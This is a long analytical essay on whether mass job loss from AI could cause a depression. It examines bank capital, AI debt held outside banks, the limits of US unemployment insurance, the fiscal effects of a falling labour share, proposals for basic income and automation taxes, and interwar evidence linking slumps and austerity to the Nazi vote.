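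Routine job losses can be concentrated in recessions even if recessions don't speed up automation. Suppose an economy starts with 100 routine jobs and machines eliminate one each year. During eight years of growth, rising demand adds one job a year, so the total stays at 100. In a two-year recession, weak demand then eliminates eight jobs and machines eliminate two, so the total falls to 90. The entire decline happens in the recession, although machines eliminated jobs at the same pace throughout.

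Evidence from other countries also gives reason for caution about blaming technology alone for the slow return of American jobs after recessions. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels examined 71 recessions in 17 developed countries outside the United States. They found that industries with more routine work or more exposure to robots had not recently been slower to regain jobs than others. If technology alone were the cause, similar countries should have had the same problem.

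Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn looked for more direct evidence in American online job advertisements from 2007 to 2015. They compared cities that the Great Recession hit hard with cities where it was milder. In the hard-hit cities, the share of advertisements asking for particular levels of education or experience rose by about 5 percentage points more than in the other cities, and the share asking for computer or analytical skills rose by 2 to 3 points more. These differences lasted until at least 2015. Employers in the hard-hit cities also invested more in equipment.

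Hershbein and Kahn's results are fairly good evidence that the recession changed how firms worked, though they don't measure how many jobs machines eliminated. Employers can also be choosier when many people are looking for work, and Alicia Modestino, Daniel Shoag and Joshua Ballance found that employers lowered their requirements again as unemployment fell after 2010. But choosiness cannot easily explain why the differences between cities lasted, or why investment rose.

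In a slump, firms would have less money to invest, which could slow automation. This may matter less for AI than for earlier machines, because an office can pay for AI by the month, while a factory has to buy a robot before it saves any wages.

### What protects banks now

American depositors had no national deposit insurance in 1930. The government now insures up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so most households have no reason to join a run. Companies often hold more than that, so they may still have reason to. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its customers had tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day, and the authorities then guaranteed all its deposits. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve has warned that AI agents could make runs even faster, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). However, American banks rely much less on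 deposits that might be withdrawn quickly than they did in 2022.

Banks also have more capital, which is money from shareholders and past profits that can absorb losses before depositors or other lenders lose anything. American banks' capital is close to a record high. In Britain, the Bank of England's benchmark for large banks is about 13 per cent of their loans and other assets, adjusted for risk. A mortgage may count for only half its value after that adjustment, so a $200,000 loan would require $13,000 of capital.

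British regulators plan to lower some bank capital requirements to match the benchmark, which was about 14 per cent until December 2025. Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026) reports that the Bank of England said "reducing capital requirements much further would risk financial instability".

The largest American banks have almost $1 trillion at stake in technology companies, data-centre developers, private credit funds and related businesses. Losing a fifth of it would cost them about $200 billion. In its 2025 stress test, the Fed calculated that 22 large banks could lose nearly $550 billion and still have more capital than the rules required. The test assumed that house prices fell by a third and unemployment reached 10 per cent. That unemployment rate is close to the one in Citrini Research's scenario for 2028 but far below the rate in 1933, so the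 test does not show whether banks would survive a depression.

The dollar and the pound now float, so the gold standard no longer limits the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England. They can also lend in a panic while keeping interest rates high. In March 2023, for example, the Fed opened an emergency lending programme for banks and raised interest rates ten days later.

### Lenders outside the banks

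High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lending funds hold much of the riskiest AI debt, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Their investors do not have deposit insurance. Some private lending funds already limit how much investors can withdraw. These limits keep a fund from having to sell its loans in a hurry, but they also leave investors without cash they may need, and may encourage people to leave other funds while they can.

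Hedge funds are another danger because they often invest with borrowed money. A fund that puts up $1 and borrows $9 loses its whole stake if its investments fall by 10 per cent. Long before that, its lenders may demand more security and force it to sell, which lowers prices for everyone else. Fisher described this kind of forced selling, but it can happen in hours. The Fed found that hedge funds were borrowing more heavily than at any time since its records began in 2013. Losses on AI shares could make them sell government bonds too, which would raise borrowing costs well beyond the technology industry.

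These losses can reach banks because banks lend to the funds. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) concludes that euro area banks would lose little directly if AI investments fell in value, but have strong links to other lenders that might lose a lot. The Federal Reserve can rescue such lenders, as it did in 2008 and 2020, but the law allows this only in an emergency, through broad programmes that the Treasury approves. Help might therefore come quickly in a sudden crash and more slowly if funds failed one at a time.

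### Inflation and government debt

Inflation was central banks' main concern at the start of December 2026. American prices had risen 3.7 per cent over the year, and conflict in the Middle East had made energy more expensive. Some Fed policymakers had suggested raising interest rates by half a percentage point that month, according to Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026).

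Central banks could still cut rates if AI layoffs brought inflation down, but cutting would be harder if energy prices kept inflation high while people lost their jobs. The ECB raised rates in July 2008 because of high energy and food prices, two months before Lehman Brothers failed. Higher rates now leave more room for cuts later, though.

Those cuts might not help borrowers as much as usual. A central bank controls short-term rates most directly, but American mortgage rates depend more on long-term ones, which can stay high if investors worry about government debt. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that government bond yields are near their highest in almost two decades in several advanced economies, and that rising public debt leaves governments less able to respond to another shock. Heavy borrowing for AI may be pushing interest rates up, so a bust could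 relieve some of that pressure.

The protections for banks also depend on governments being able to borrow. A government would bear many of the losses on guaranteed mortgages and might have to lend to the deposit insurance fund, while paying unemployment benefits and collecting less tax.

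## Would unemployment insurance and public finances hold?

The United States now has the national unemployment insurance it lacked in 1930, and Congress has extended it in many recessions. But most unemployed people receive nothing from it, and it works best for those who will soon find similar jobs. The federal government could probably afford to expand it for several years. A permanent shift of income from workers to the owners of AI would be harder to manage, because governments raise most of their money by taxing people's earnings.

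### How American unemployment insurance works

Each state runs its own scheme under federal rules, and employers pay for it through payroll taxes. The Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* (2026) explains that claimants must have lost their job involuntarily, have earned enough recently and be looking for work. Self-employed people generally do not qualify.

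In 2025 only 28 per cent of unemployed Americans received benefits, according to Chiarenza's *Why don’t more out-of-work people receive unemployment insurance?* The share ranged from 8 per cent in Florida to 52 per cent in Minnesota. Recipients get about 40 per cent of their previous weekly pay. If recipients had earned about as much as other unemployed people, benefits replaced only about 11 per cent of unemployed people's total lost pay (0.28 × 0.40).

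Coverage is low partly because unemployment insurance is designed mainly for people who have been laid off. Figures in *Understanding Eligibility and Take-Up in State Unemployment Insurance Programs* (Cramer and Nunn, 2026) imply that only about 38 per cent of unemployed people in 2024 were in that group. Most of the others had quit, or were entering or returning to the workforce. A wave of layoffs would therefore raise the share of unemployed people who receive benefits. But some eligible people never claim. The St. Louis Fed's *Unemployment Insurance Eligibility, Replacement and Takeup Rates across the U.S* (2026) found that between 1996 and 2016 the share of eligible people who claimed ranged from 45 to 88 per cent across states.

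Most states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks, but 16 states offer fewer, and Arkansas, Florida and Tennessee offer only 12, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?* Federal law adds up to 13 or 20 weeks in states where unemployment is high enough, but no state met that condition in autumn 2026.

States are supposed to save in good years to pay unemployment benefits in the next recession. In January 2026 they held $75.3 billion and owed the federal government $21.4 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *State Unemployment Insurance Trust Fund Solvency Report 2026*. Only 18 states had the recommended minimum, enough to pay a year of benefits in a typical recession, down from 31 at the start of 2020. California owed nearly all of the debt and had $20 million in reserve. Because it has not repaid the debt,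 its employers owed up to $126 in federal unemployment tax for each worker in 2025, three times the normal $42.

The unemployment insurance system came under its greatest strain in 2020. The number of people starting benefits jumped from 5.1 million in fiscal year 2019 to 29.7 million in fiscal year 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Outlook*. The Los Angeles Times' *Report chronicles missteps by state unemployment agencies* (2021) described a report on 12 states that blamed old computer systems and too few staff for delays that left millions waiting for their money. Congress's audit office, the GAO, later estimated that between $100 billion and $135 billion was lost to fraud, or 11 to 15 per cent of the benefits it counted as paid during the pandemic.

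After the pandemic, GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2022) called for a plan to transform the system. The Labor Department published one in 2024, but as of April 2026 it was reviewing its approach to fit the new administration's priorities. Claims from AI layoffs would probably arrive more slowly than claims did in spring 2020, giving state offices more time to hire staff.

### Temporary layoffs and lost occupations

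A factory worker waiting for orders to recover may need only a few months of benefits, but a translator whose occupation is shrinking may need to retrain for two years. About 36 per cent of recipients used up their regular benefits in the year to July 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. Cramer and Nunn found that since 2000, longer spells of unemployment and shorter state limits on benefits have reduced the share of unemployed people who are eligible.

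Unemployment insurance also does little for people who find lower-paid jobs. Taking a full-time job normally ends the benefits, even at three quarters of the old salary, and displaced workers' pay can stay low for years.

Well-paid office workers would lose the most income, because every state caps the weekly payment. Someone on $120,000 a year earns about $2,300 a week. NELP's *UI Benefits Have Not Kept Up With the Rise in Unemployment* (2026) lists maximum weekly benefits of $1,152 in Washington state and $235 in Mississippi, which would replace about half and a tenth of that pay. High earners account for a large share of consumer spending, so the caps make unemployment insurance a weaker automatic stabiliser against AI layoffs than against layoffs of low-paid staff.

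Graduates who never find a first job usually get no unemployment benefits, because they have no record of earnings. If AI mainly reduces hiring, as the ADP payroll data suggest, unemployment could rise without much increase in benefits. Between January 2025 and February 2026, the number of unemployed Americans grew by nearly 700,000, but the number on state benefits stayed at about 1.85 million. NELP, which campaigns for workers' rights, blames state rules and procedures. Weak hiring could also explain the gap, since new entrants and people who have used up their benefits do not count as recipients.

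Germany's insurance is more generous. It pays 60 per cent of previous take-home pay, or 67 per cent to parents, for up to a year, and for up to two years to the oldest workers. The American figure of 40 per cent is a share of pay before tax, so the difference is smaller than it looks. Germans who use up their insurance can then claim a means-tested allowance with no fixed time limit. But Germany also requires a work record, normally 12 months of contributions in the previous 30 months, so its insurance does not cover graduates who have never had a job. Denmark does cover new graduates, paying a reduced benefit to those who join an unemployment fund.

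### The cost of ten million more unemployed people

Ten million more unemployed people would raise the American unemployment rate from 4.0 to about 10 per cent, close to its peak after the financial crisis. Daron Acemoglu, a sceptic about AI's effect on productivity, says in *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) that AI could "definitely" do 10 per cent of jobs within ten years. That would be about 16 million jobs, but many displaced workers would find other work, so ten million more unemployed at once is a severe case.

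The average benefit was $492 a week in the year to July 2026, so paying it to one person for a whole year would cost about $25,600. The total depends on how many of the ten million qualify and for how long.

| Who receives the average benefit | Cost over a year |
|---|---|
| 28 per cent at any time, as in 2025 | $72 billion |
| All ten million, for 26 weeks | $128 billion |
| All ten million, for the whole year | $256 billion |

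Governments would also lose tax revenue. If the $492 weekly benefit is 40 per cent of previous pay, the average person earned about $64,000 a year, and ten million people would together lose $640 billion a year in pay. If taxes took 30 per cent of that, governments would lose $192 billion a year, more than it would cost to pay everyone benefits for 26 weeks. Higher taxes on company profits might recover some of it.

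Even the most expensive case comes to about $450 billion including lost tax revenue, or roughly 1.4 per cent of GDP. In the 2020 fiscal year the government spent about $471 billion on unemployment benefits alone, including the temporary pandemic supplement. The federal government could therefore borrow to cover this for a few years, although high interest rates would make borrowing more expensive than in 2020.

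Unlike the federal government, most states must balance their operating budgets, so when tax receipts fall they tend to cut services or raise taxes, which deepens a slump. They can borrow from the federal government to pay unemployment benefits, but not to pay teachers' salaries. Congress sent states extra money in 2009 and 2020, and it would probably need to do so again.

### Taxes that depend on wages

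In an ordinary recession, tax receipts fall but recover when people go back to work. If AI permanently moves income from wages to profits, the loss of revenue could be permanent too.

Personal income tax and social insurance contributions supply roughly two thirds of all tax revenue in both the United States and Germany. Taxes on labour supply less than that, because some of the income tax falls on dividends, pensions and other income. Germany relies more than the United States on contributions taken directly from wages. In the United States, payroll taxes provide about a third of federal revenue, and corporate income tax provides a tenth or less.

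*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) sets out the problem as a budget equation. With every amount measured as a share of national output, the deficit is

b = E − τ_L·L − τ_K(1 − L) − τ_C(1 − E) − z,

where E is spending on public services, L is the labour share, and τ_L, τ_K and τ_C are the tax rates on labour, capital and consumption. The last term, z, covers other taxes minus transfers and other spending. If labour pays a higher rate than capital, a fall in L increases the deficit.

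Suppose a government taxes labour income at 30 per cent and capital income at 15 per cent. If the labour share fell from 56 to 46 per cent, as in Citrini Research's scenario, revenue from these two taxes would fall from 23.4 to 21.9 per cent of output. The government could recover the difference by raising the tax rate on capital income to about 18 per cent. Without that increase, it would still collect as much money as before if AI raised output by about 7 per cent.

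Growth may not close the budget gap so easily. People usually expect better hospitals and schools as they get richer, so public spending may grow along with output, and the gap would remain. Growth would close it if governments kept providing the same amount of public services as before.

Capital income is also harder to tax than the arithmetic implies. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) points out that the profits from AI may go to owners of software and patents in other countries. Higher taxes on capital can discourage investment. Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, therefore suggest relying more on consumption taxes, which the owners of AI pay when they spend their gains. Later, if AI systems used most of the economy's resources, people's consumption might be too small a tax base, and governments would have to tax the AI systems directly.

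### Longer benefits, wage insurance and retraining

The U.S. Senate's *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* would tie extra weeks of benefits to each state's total unemployment rate. The standard trigger counts only people drawing benefits, so it misses those whose benefits have run out. According to the legislative news site Legis1, the bill would also guarantee at least 26 weeks of benefits in every state, raise the share of pay that benefits replace and create an allowance for some jobseekers whom unemployment insurance doesn't cover. Depending on its rules, that allowance could help graduates who have never been hired.

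The main objection is that generous benefits give people less reason to take a job. The Chicago Booth commentary warns that employers would have to offer higher wages to attract workers, and so would create fewer jobs. This is a bigger concern when employers struggle to fill vacancies than when there are too few jobs. Benefits could therefore become more generous as unemployment rises and less so as it falls.

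Wage insurance deals better with a permanent loss of pay. If it covered half the lost pay, someone who went from an $80,000 job to a $60,000 one would receive $10,000 a year for a limited time. People have to find work to receive it, so it does not reward them for staying unemployed. The federal trial for older workers displaced by trade gave good results, but wage insurance cannot help someone who finds no job.

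Retraining has helped some displaced workers, but its value depends on choosing an occupation that will still need people, which becomes harder if AI keeps taking over new tasks. The government would also struggle to limit help to workers who lost their jobs to AI, since an employer may cut staff because of new software, poor sales or both. Programmes open to every displaced worker would cost more but avoid long disputes over the cause.

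### Basic income and public ownership

A universal basic income would reach graduates, the self-employed and everyone else whom unemployment insurance misses, but it would also go to millions of people who have jobs. Paying $12,000 a year to 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion, or a tenth of GDP. That is nearly thirteen times the cost of paying ten million unemployed people the average unemployment benefit for a year.

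A tax of about 15 per cent on all household consumption could fund the $12,000 payments if people did not cut their spending. Consumption taxes usually take a larger share of poor people's income, because poor people save less. But someone who spent $30,000 would pay $4,500 in tax and receive $12,000, while someone who spent $200,000 would pay $30,000 and also receive $12,000. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that combining the tax with the payments reduces income inequality. If the government instead used the money to subsidise AI or invest in capital, the tax would increase inequality.

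The public could also own part of the AI industry. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz for companies to pay a tax in shares instead of cash. If AI moved income from workers to shareholders, some of it would come back to the public. But a fund with $1 trillion of shares that paid out 4 per cent a year would have only $40 billion to distribute, about $150 per adult. Its value would also fall in an AI bust, just when people might need the money. Public ownership could be a useful long-term investment, but it would not help much in the first years of mass job loss.

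### A tax on automation

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas judge policies by whether they stop firms from automating too much. In their model, firms automate more than is good for them as a group because most of the sales lost when one firm replaces workers are lost by its rivals. A basic income supports sales, but people receive it whether or not a firm automates, so the firm gains as much as before from replacing one more worker. A tax on profits also fails, because a firm that keeps 70 per cent of its profit still does best by making that profit as large as possible.

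The table applies the policies to the five-firm example, in which automating a task saves 70 per cent of a wage and costs the firms a combined 35 per cent of a wage in lost sales.

| Policy | Tasks firms automate | Best share for firms jointly | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 35% | 28 |
| Basic income, or a tax on profits | 63% | 35% | 28 |
| Workers receive half of profits | 61% | 35% | 26 |
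| Three of the five firms agree to hold back | 55% on average | 35% | 20 |
| Displaced workers recover 60% of their pay instead of 30% | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| Automation tax of 28% of the wage | 35% | 35% | 0 |

Retraining and wage insurance can narrow the gap because they help displaced workers recover more of their pay. An agreement among firms would also help for as long as it lasted. Only the tax closes the gap. If ℓ is the total loss of sales per automated task and N is the number of firms, the right tax is

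τ = ℓ(1 − 1/N).

Here the tax is 0.35 × 0.8, or 28 per cent of the wage, which equals the loss a firm imposes on its four rivals. If the government spent the revenue on successful retraining, displaced workers would recover more of their pay and the tax could fall over time.

The case for this tax depends on how much spending automation removes. If displaced workers recovered 75 per cent of their pay, as those in the Pennsylvania study roughly did, the right rate would be 10 per cent. If they moved into better-paid work, the right policy would be a subsidy instead of a tax. The ranking also covers only this problem. Basic income ranks low because it does not slow automation, but it could still keep people out of poverty, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas see it as a useful addition to the tax.

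The tax would be hard to run because a tax office can check payrolls and software purchases but cannot easily count the workers a growing firm would have hired without AI. But the rate does not have to be exact. In the model, the damage depends on the square of the gap between the actual rate and the right one, so a tax at half the right rate would remove three quarters of the damage.

A second objection is that the tax would also discourage automation that makes goods cheaper or better. In the basic model, AI produces exactly as much as the worker it replaces, so the model leaves out most of this loss. Firms might also move the work abroad. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international agreements or border charges like those some governments use for carbon emissions. But it is harder to tell whether AI helped to produce an imported service than to weigh a shipment of steel.

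Most proposals in 2026 were for a simpler levy on AI use, for example on each unit of text a model processes. Such a levy would fall equally on a hospital that used AI to help its doctors and a company that used it to replace its staff. The technology entrepreneur Palmer Luckey objects that it would make foreign models more attractive and require the government to monitor how people use AI.

In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) want to tax AI while avoiding taxes on productive investment, so they distinguish AI services that consumers buy from AI that firms use to produce other things. This would leave untaxed most of the automation that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas want to discourage. So far Korinek and Lockwood have the stronger case, because displacement has been slow and there is little sign that it is reducing total spending. Mass layoffs with falling profits would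 be a good reason to reconsider.

### What has become law

Very little of this has been enacted. The extended benefits that can start automatically date from a 1970 law, and 30 states run short-time work programmes like Germany's. Legis1 lists a "millionaires" provision, which restricts benefits for people with very high wages, as one of the few changes to unemployment insurance in the current Congress. The Senate bill for longer benefits has not passed. The general basic income, public ownership stakes and taxes on automation or AI use described above are also only proposals. Wage insurance for workers displaced by trade lapsed in 2022, along with the rest of the aid programme for those workers.

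Congress has created temporary extra unemployment benefits nine times since 1958, each time in response to a recession, so people who lose their jobs to AI while the economy is growing cannot count on the same help. In July 2026, when more than 200 economists and AI researchers called for action, House Democrats were still holding a listening session on AI and jobs. Guggenheim reported that many senior Democrats privately preferred to wait until the next Congress to publish a bill on the most advanced AI.

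## Would mass job loss break democratic politics?

The worst institutional failure of the Depression was the collapse of German democracy in 1933. The dictatorship that replaced it started a world war and murdered millions of people. About a third of the German workforce was unemployed that year, and the evidence links the slump to the Nazis' rise, but less directly than many people assume. The unemployed themselves were more likely to vote Communist, and American democracy survived a slump about as deep as Germany's.

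### Austerity and the Nazi vote

The Nazis won less than 3 per cent of the vote in 1928, 18.3 per cent in September 1930 and 37.3 per cent in July 1932, when they became the largest party. From 1930 to 1932 Chancellor Heinrich Brüning used emergency decrees to raise taxes and cut public pay, services and benefits. Adjusted for prices, spending fell by 8 per cent in the German states and by 14 per cent at the national level.

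Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues (2021), in *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party*, tracked spending in 98 cities and taxes in 1,024 districts across four elections. The Nazi vote was higher where austerity was harsher, by a quarter to a half of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of austerity.

Economic collapse could have caused both the spending cuts and the Nazi vote. To check, the researchers measured how much each city had relied on central government money in 1929. When Brüning cut these payments everywhere, the most dependent cities lost the most, whatever the state of their local economies. The effect estimated this way was about 15 per cent larger than in the simple comparison. Neighbouring districts on opposite sides of a state border, with similar economies but different budgets, showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that the cuts themselves won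 votes for the Nazis.

Most of the effect came from cuts to health and welfare. Death rates rose where health spending fell furthest. Controlling for death rates weakens the link between health spending and the Nazi vote by about a third. Hjalmar Schacht, a former head of the central bank, warned in October 1930 that if Germans starved, "there are going to be many more Hitlers".

Austerity is a weaker explanation for the Nazis' first breakthrough. Brüning's first austerity plan dates from July 1930, only two months before the Nazi vote jumped to 18.3 per cent, and few voters could have felt its effects by then. The timing fits better in 1932. Brüning's successor began to relax austerity in the second half of that year, and the Nazi vote fell to 33.1 per cent in November, but the economy was also improving and Germany's war debts had in effect been cancelled.

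### A bank failure and a scapegoat

Danatbank, Germany's second-largest bank, failed in July 1931 after a textile company defaulted on loans worth 80 per cent of the bank's equity. In *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization*, Doerr, Gissler and colleagues compared 209 cities by whether they had a Danatbank branch or many firms that banked with it. Incomes fell by about 14 per cent in the average city, and by about 8 percentage points more in those with such ties to the bank.

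Between September 1930 and July 1932, the Nazi vote rose by 17.2 percentage points in the average city. Exposure to the failed Danatbank added as much as 2.9 points. The exposed cities had not favoured the Nazis more before the bank failed, which makes it more likely that the failure caused the extra gain. But fewer than half of the cities were exposed, so the effect accounts for only about 1.3 points of the average rise. That estimate excludes any effect the nationwide panic had on all cities alike.

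Economic damage alone did not produce the extra votes. Dresdner Bank failed at the same time and hurt local economies about as badly, but the Nazi vote did not surge in the same way in the cities that relied on it. Doerr and colleagues attribute the difference to Nazi propaganda, which blamed the crisis on Danatbank's Jewish manager, Jakob Goldschmidt, and largely ignored the heads of the other banks. In places with a long history of anti-Semitism, exposure to Danatbank added about 6 percentage points to the Nazi vote.

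### Why the unemployed voted Communist

German ballots were secret, so there is no direct record of how the unemployed voted. In *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*, King, Rosen and colleagues (2008) estimated it from the occupations and election results of 681 areas. They found that unemployed people were less likely than the average voter to support the Nazis. Unemployed voters leaned towards the Communists and, in Protestant areas, also towards the Social Democrats.

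Both choices made sense, because the Communists aimed their policies at people without work, while the Nazis praised private property and enterprise, which meant little to someone with neither a business nor a job. The Nazis' strongest supporters were shopkeepers, craftsmen, small farmers and others who worked for themselves. The slump cut their incomes, often severely, but they could not be laid off, so they had little use for unemployment benefits and wanted a party that promised to revive business. Domestic workers and people who helped in a family business also favoured the Nazis in Protestant areas. In Catholic areas, many domestic workers stayed loyal to the Centre Party, which had close ties to the Church and its welfare organisations.

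These estimates are uncertain, and one result doesn't fit the pattern, because self-employed people in Catholic areas with high unemployment mostly backed the Social Democrats and the Centre Party. But the general finding matters for AI because people who keep working on a much lower income may react differently from people who have no job.

Job loss still weakened German democracy, because the Communists wanted to overthrow the constitution too. In November 1932 parties hostile to the democratic system won 58 per cent of the vote, which left no majority in parliament willing to defend it. The Nazis then gained power by appointment rather than through an election victory. President Paul von Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor in January 1933, after the Nazi vote had begun to fall.

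### Where democracy held

Germany was an extreme case. *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, by de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, covers 171 elections in 28 countries between the wars. For parties that wanted to replace the political system, the table shows their vote in the last election before the slump and their highest vote afterward.

| Country | Far right before (%) | Far right at peak (%) | Communists before (%) | Communists at far right's or own peak (%) |
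|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.6 | 43.2 | 10.6 | 16.9 |
| Romania | 1.2 | 25.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Belgium | 0 | 18.6 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| Sweden | 0 | 0.7 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Britain | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| United States | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The German peak includes the DNVP, a nationalist party that had turned against democracy by then.)

Long slumps helped the far right more than a single bad year did. Where a far-right party already existed, a drop of about 13 percentage points in economic growth over three years raised its vote by about 1.8 points. The effect was 2.9 points in countries that had not been democracies before 1914 and almost zero in older democracies. The far right also gained more in countries that had lost the First World War. Weaker evidence suggests that it did better where small parties could easily enter parliament.

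Even so, the economy explains only part of the far right's rise in Germany. De Bromhead and colleagues' estimates imply that the slump added about 8 percentage points to the far-right vote between 1928 and 1932. The actual rise was about 40 points, or 19 if two other nationalist parties are counted as extremist throughout the period.

The United States had a long democratic history and an electoral system that made it hard for new parties to win seats. Its voters could replace Hoover in 1932 with a government that greatly expanded relief. Britain shared the first two advantages and had a milder slump.

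Sweden's electoral rules were much more open to small parties, so they cannot explain why its democracy survived. Sweden had stayed out of the war and left the gold standard early. In 1933 its Social Democrats also agreed to support farm prices, and in return the farmers' party backed public works for the unemployed. The deal helped two groups whose German counterparts were turning to the Communists and the Nazis. Sweden had all these advantages at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

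Extremist parties sometimes won substantial support even in countries with long-established parliamentary systems. In Belgium, which had also been on the winning side in the First World War, the far right won 18.6 per cent of the vote in 1936. Belgian democracy still survived until Germany invaded in 1940.

### Robots and elections

Machines helped provoke the Luddite and Swing riots, but modern voters can express their anger at the polls. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied how robot adoption affected voting in western Europe. A person's current job is a poor guide to how much robots have hurt them, because a welder who lost work to a robot may now drive a van. The researchers therefore estimated which jobs each person would probably have held before robots spread, how easily machines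 could do those jobs, and how quickly their country was adding robots.

People more exposed to robots were more likely to support the radical right, after allowing for traditional values, the effects of trade, hostility to immigrants and worries about status. An earlier working paper by Anelli and the same co-authors, covering 14 countries from 1993 to 2016, suggests why. More exposed people felt worse off, were less satisfied with democracy and were less confident that they could influence politics.

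In *Political Machinery* (2018), Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found that in the 2016 American presidential election, Donald Trump did better in areas where robots had spread more. They calculated that if robot exposure had not grown in the years just before the election, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency.

That result is less dramatic than it sounds because Trump won each of the three states by less than one percentage point, and almost anything that moved a few votes could have changed the outcome. The areas with the most robots also had other troubles, including competition from imports, whose effects are hard to separate from those of automation. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig described automation as only one of many causes of the shift to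 the right. He suspected that the decline of unions was part of the reason, but had not yet tested the idea.

The Nazi vote rose by nearly 35 percentage points in four years, far more than the shift that decided the 2016 election. But the local effects researchers can measure for the 1930s were also fairly small, such as the 2.9 points from the failure of Danatbank. Most of the Nazi gain was a national swing, which comparisons between places largely miss. If AI caused a national slump, the robot studies would therefore be a poor guide to how many voters might turn to extremists, especially because robots eliminated only a tiny share of American jobs.

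The parties are different too. De Bromhead and colleagues counted parties that openly wanted to overthrow the political system, whereas most of today's radical-right parties compete for power within it. Some may weaken courts or the press once in office, but a vote for a radical-right party is not in itself evidence that democracy is failing.

Colantone sees one reason for optimism. People hurt by automation vote in similar ways to people hurt by trade, but firms that buy robots tend to be successful. He told Bocconi University that their profits could pay for redistribution and rebuilding regional economies. Governments would still have to tax those profits and spend the money where people had lost work.

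### What voters have done about AI so far

Americans in both parties worry about AI and jobs. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025, 71 per cent of respondents were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Pew Research Center surveys that year found that about half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI.

Fear of losing work to machines does not necessarily change what people want from government. In *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), the political scientist Baobao Zhang told American workers about the effects of automation in three survey experiments. The information convinced them that automation threatened jobs, but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. Reading about a threat is much milder than losing a job, and the experiments came before ChatGPT. They still suggest that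 people hurt by AI might blame immigrants or foreign competition instead of AI, much as many Germans blamed Jews for a banking crisis.

The clearest votes so far have been about data centres. On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures, by CNBC's count, and sided against data centres in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents mainly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution (Capital B, *Revolting Against Data Centers*, 2026).

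These votes show that opposition to AI can win elections, but they are not evidence of growing extremism, because residents used an ordinary democratic procedure to block projects they disliked. Such votes would do little for people who lost their jobs, since a town that rejects a data centre cannot stop its employers from using AI. Mass displacement has not happened, so recent elections cannot show how voters would react to it.

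### How office workers might react

The workers most exposed to AI are better educated and often better paid than the factory workers replaced by robots. Many know how to organise a campaign or contact a politician, so they may be harder to ignore. American film and television writers, who have a strong union, went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. But most American office workers have no union, and people competing for the same few vacancies may find it hard to act together.

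The evidence from Germany is mixed. King and colleagues found that white-collar workers in Protestant areas supported the Nazis at about the national rate, so office work did not make people especially extreme. But austerity raised the Nazi vote more in districts with many civil servants and self-employed people, which suggests that people with something to lose can react strongly to falling incomes. A manager who ends up driving for Uber may have more in common with a struggling German shopkeeper of that era than with an unemployed factory worker.

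Trouble paying their mortgages could make office workers even angrier. Doerr and colleagues cite Gyöngyösi and Verner's research on Hungary, where a currency crisis increased the burden of household debts and a far-right party gained votes by promising relief. Mainstream parties could promise relief too, so the political effect of widespread mortgage trouble would depend partly on which parties did so first.

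Young graduates who cannot find suitable work are another possible source of unrest. In *Why Was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?* (2012), Filipe Campante and Davin Chor argue that rising education combined with poor job prospects contributed to the Arab Spring protests, which began in late 2010. The protests were mostly against authoritarian governments, and many protesters wanted democracy.
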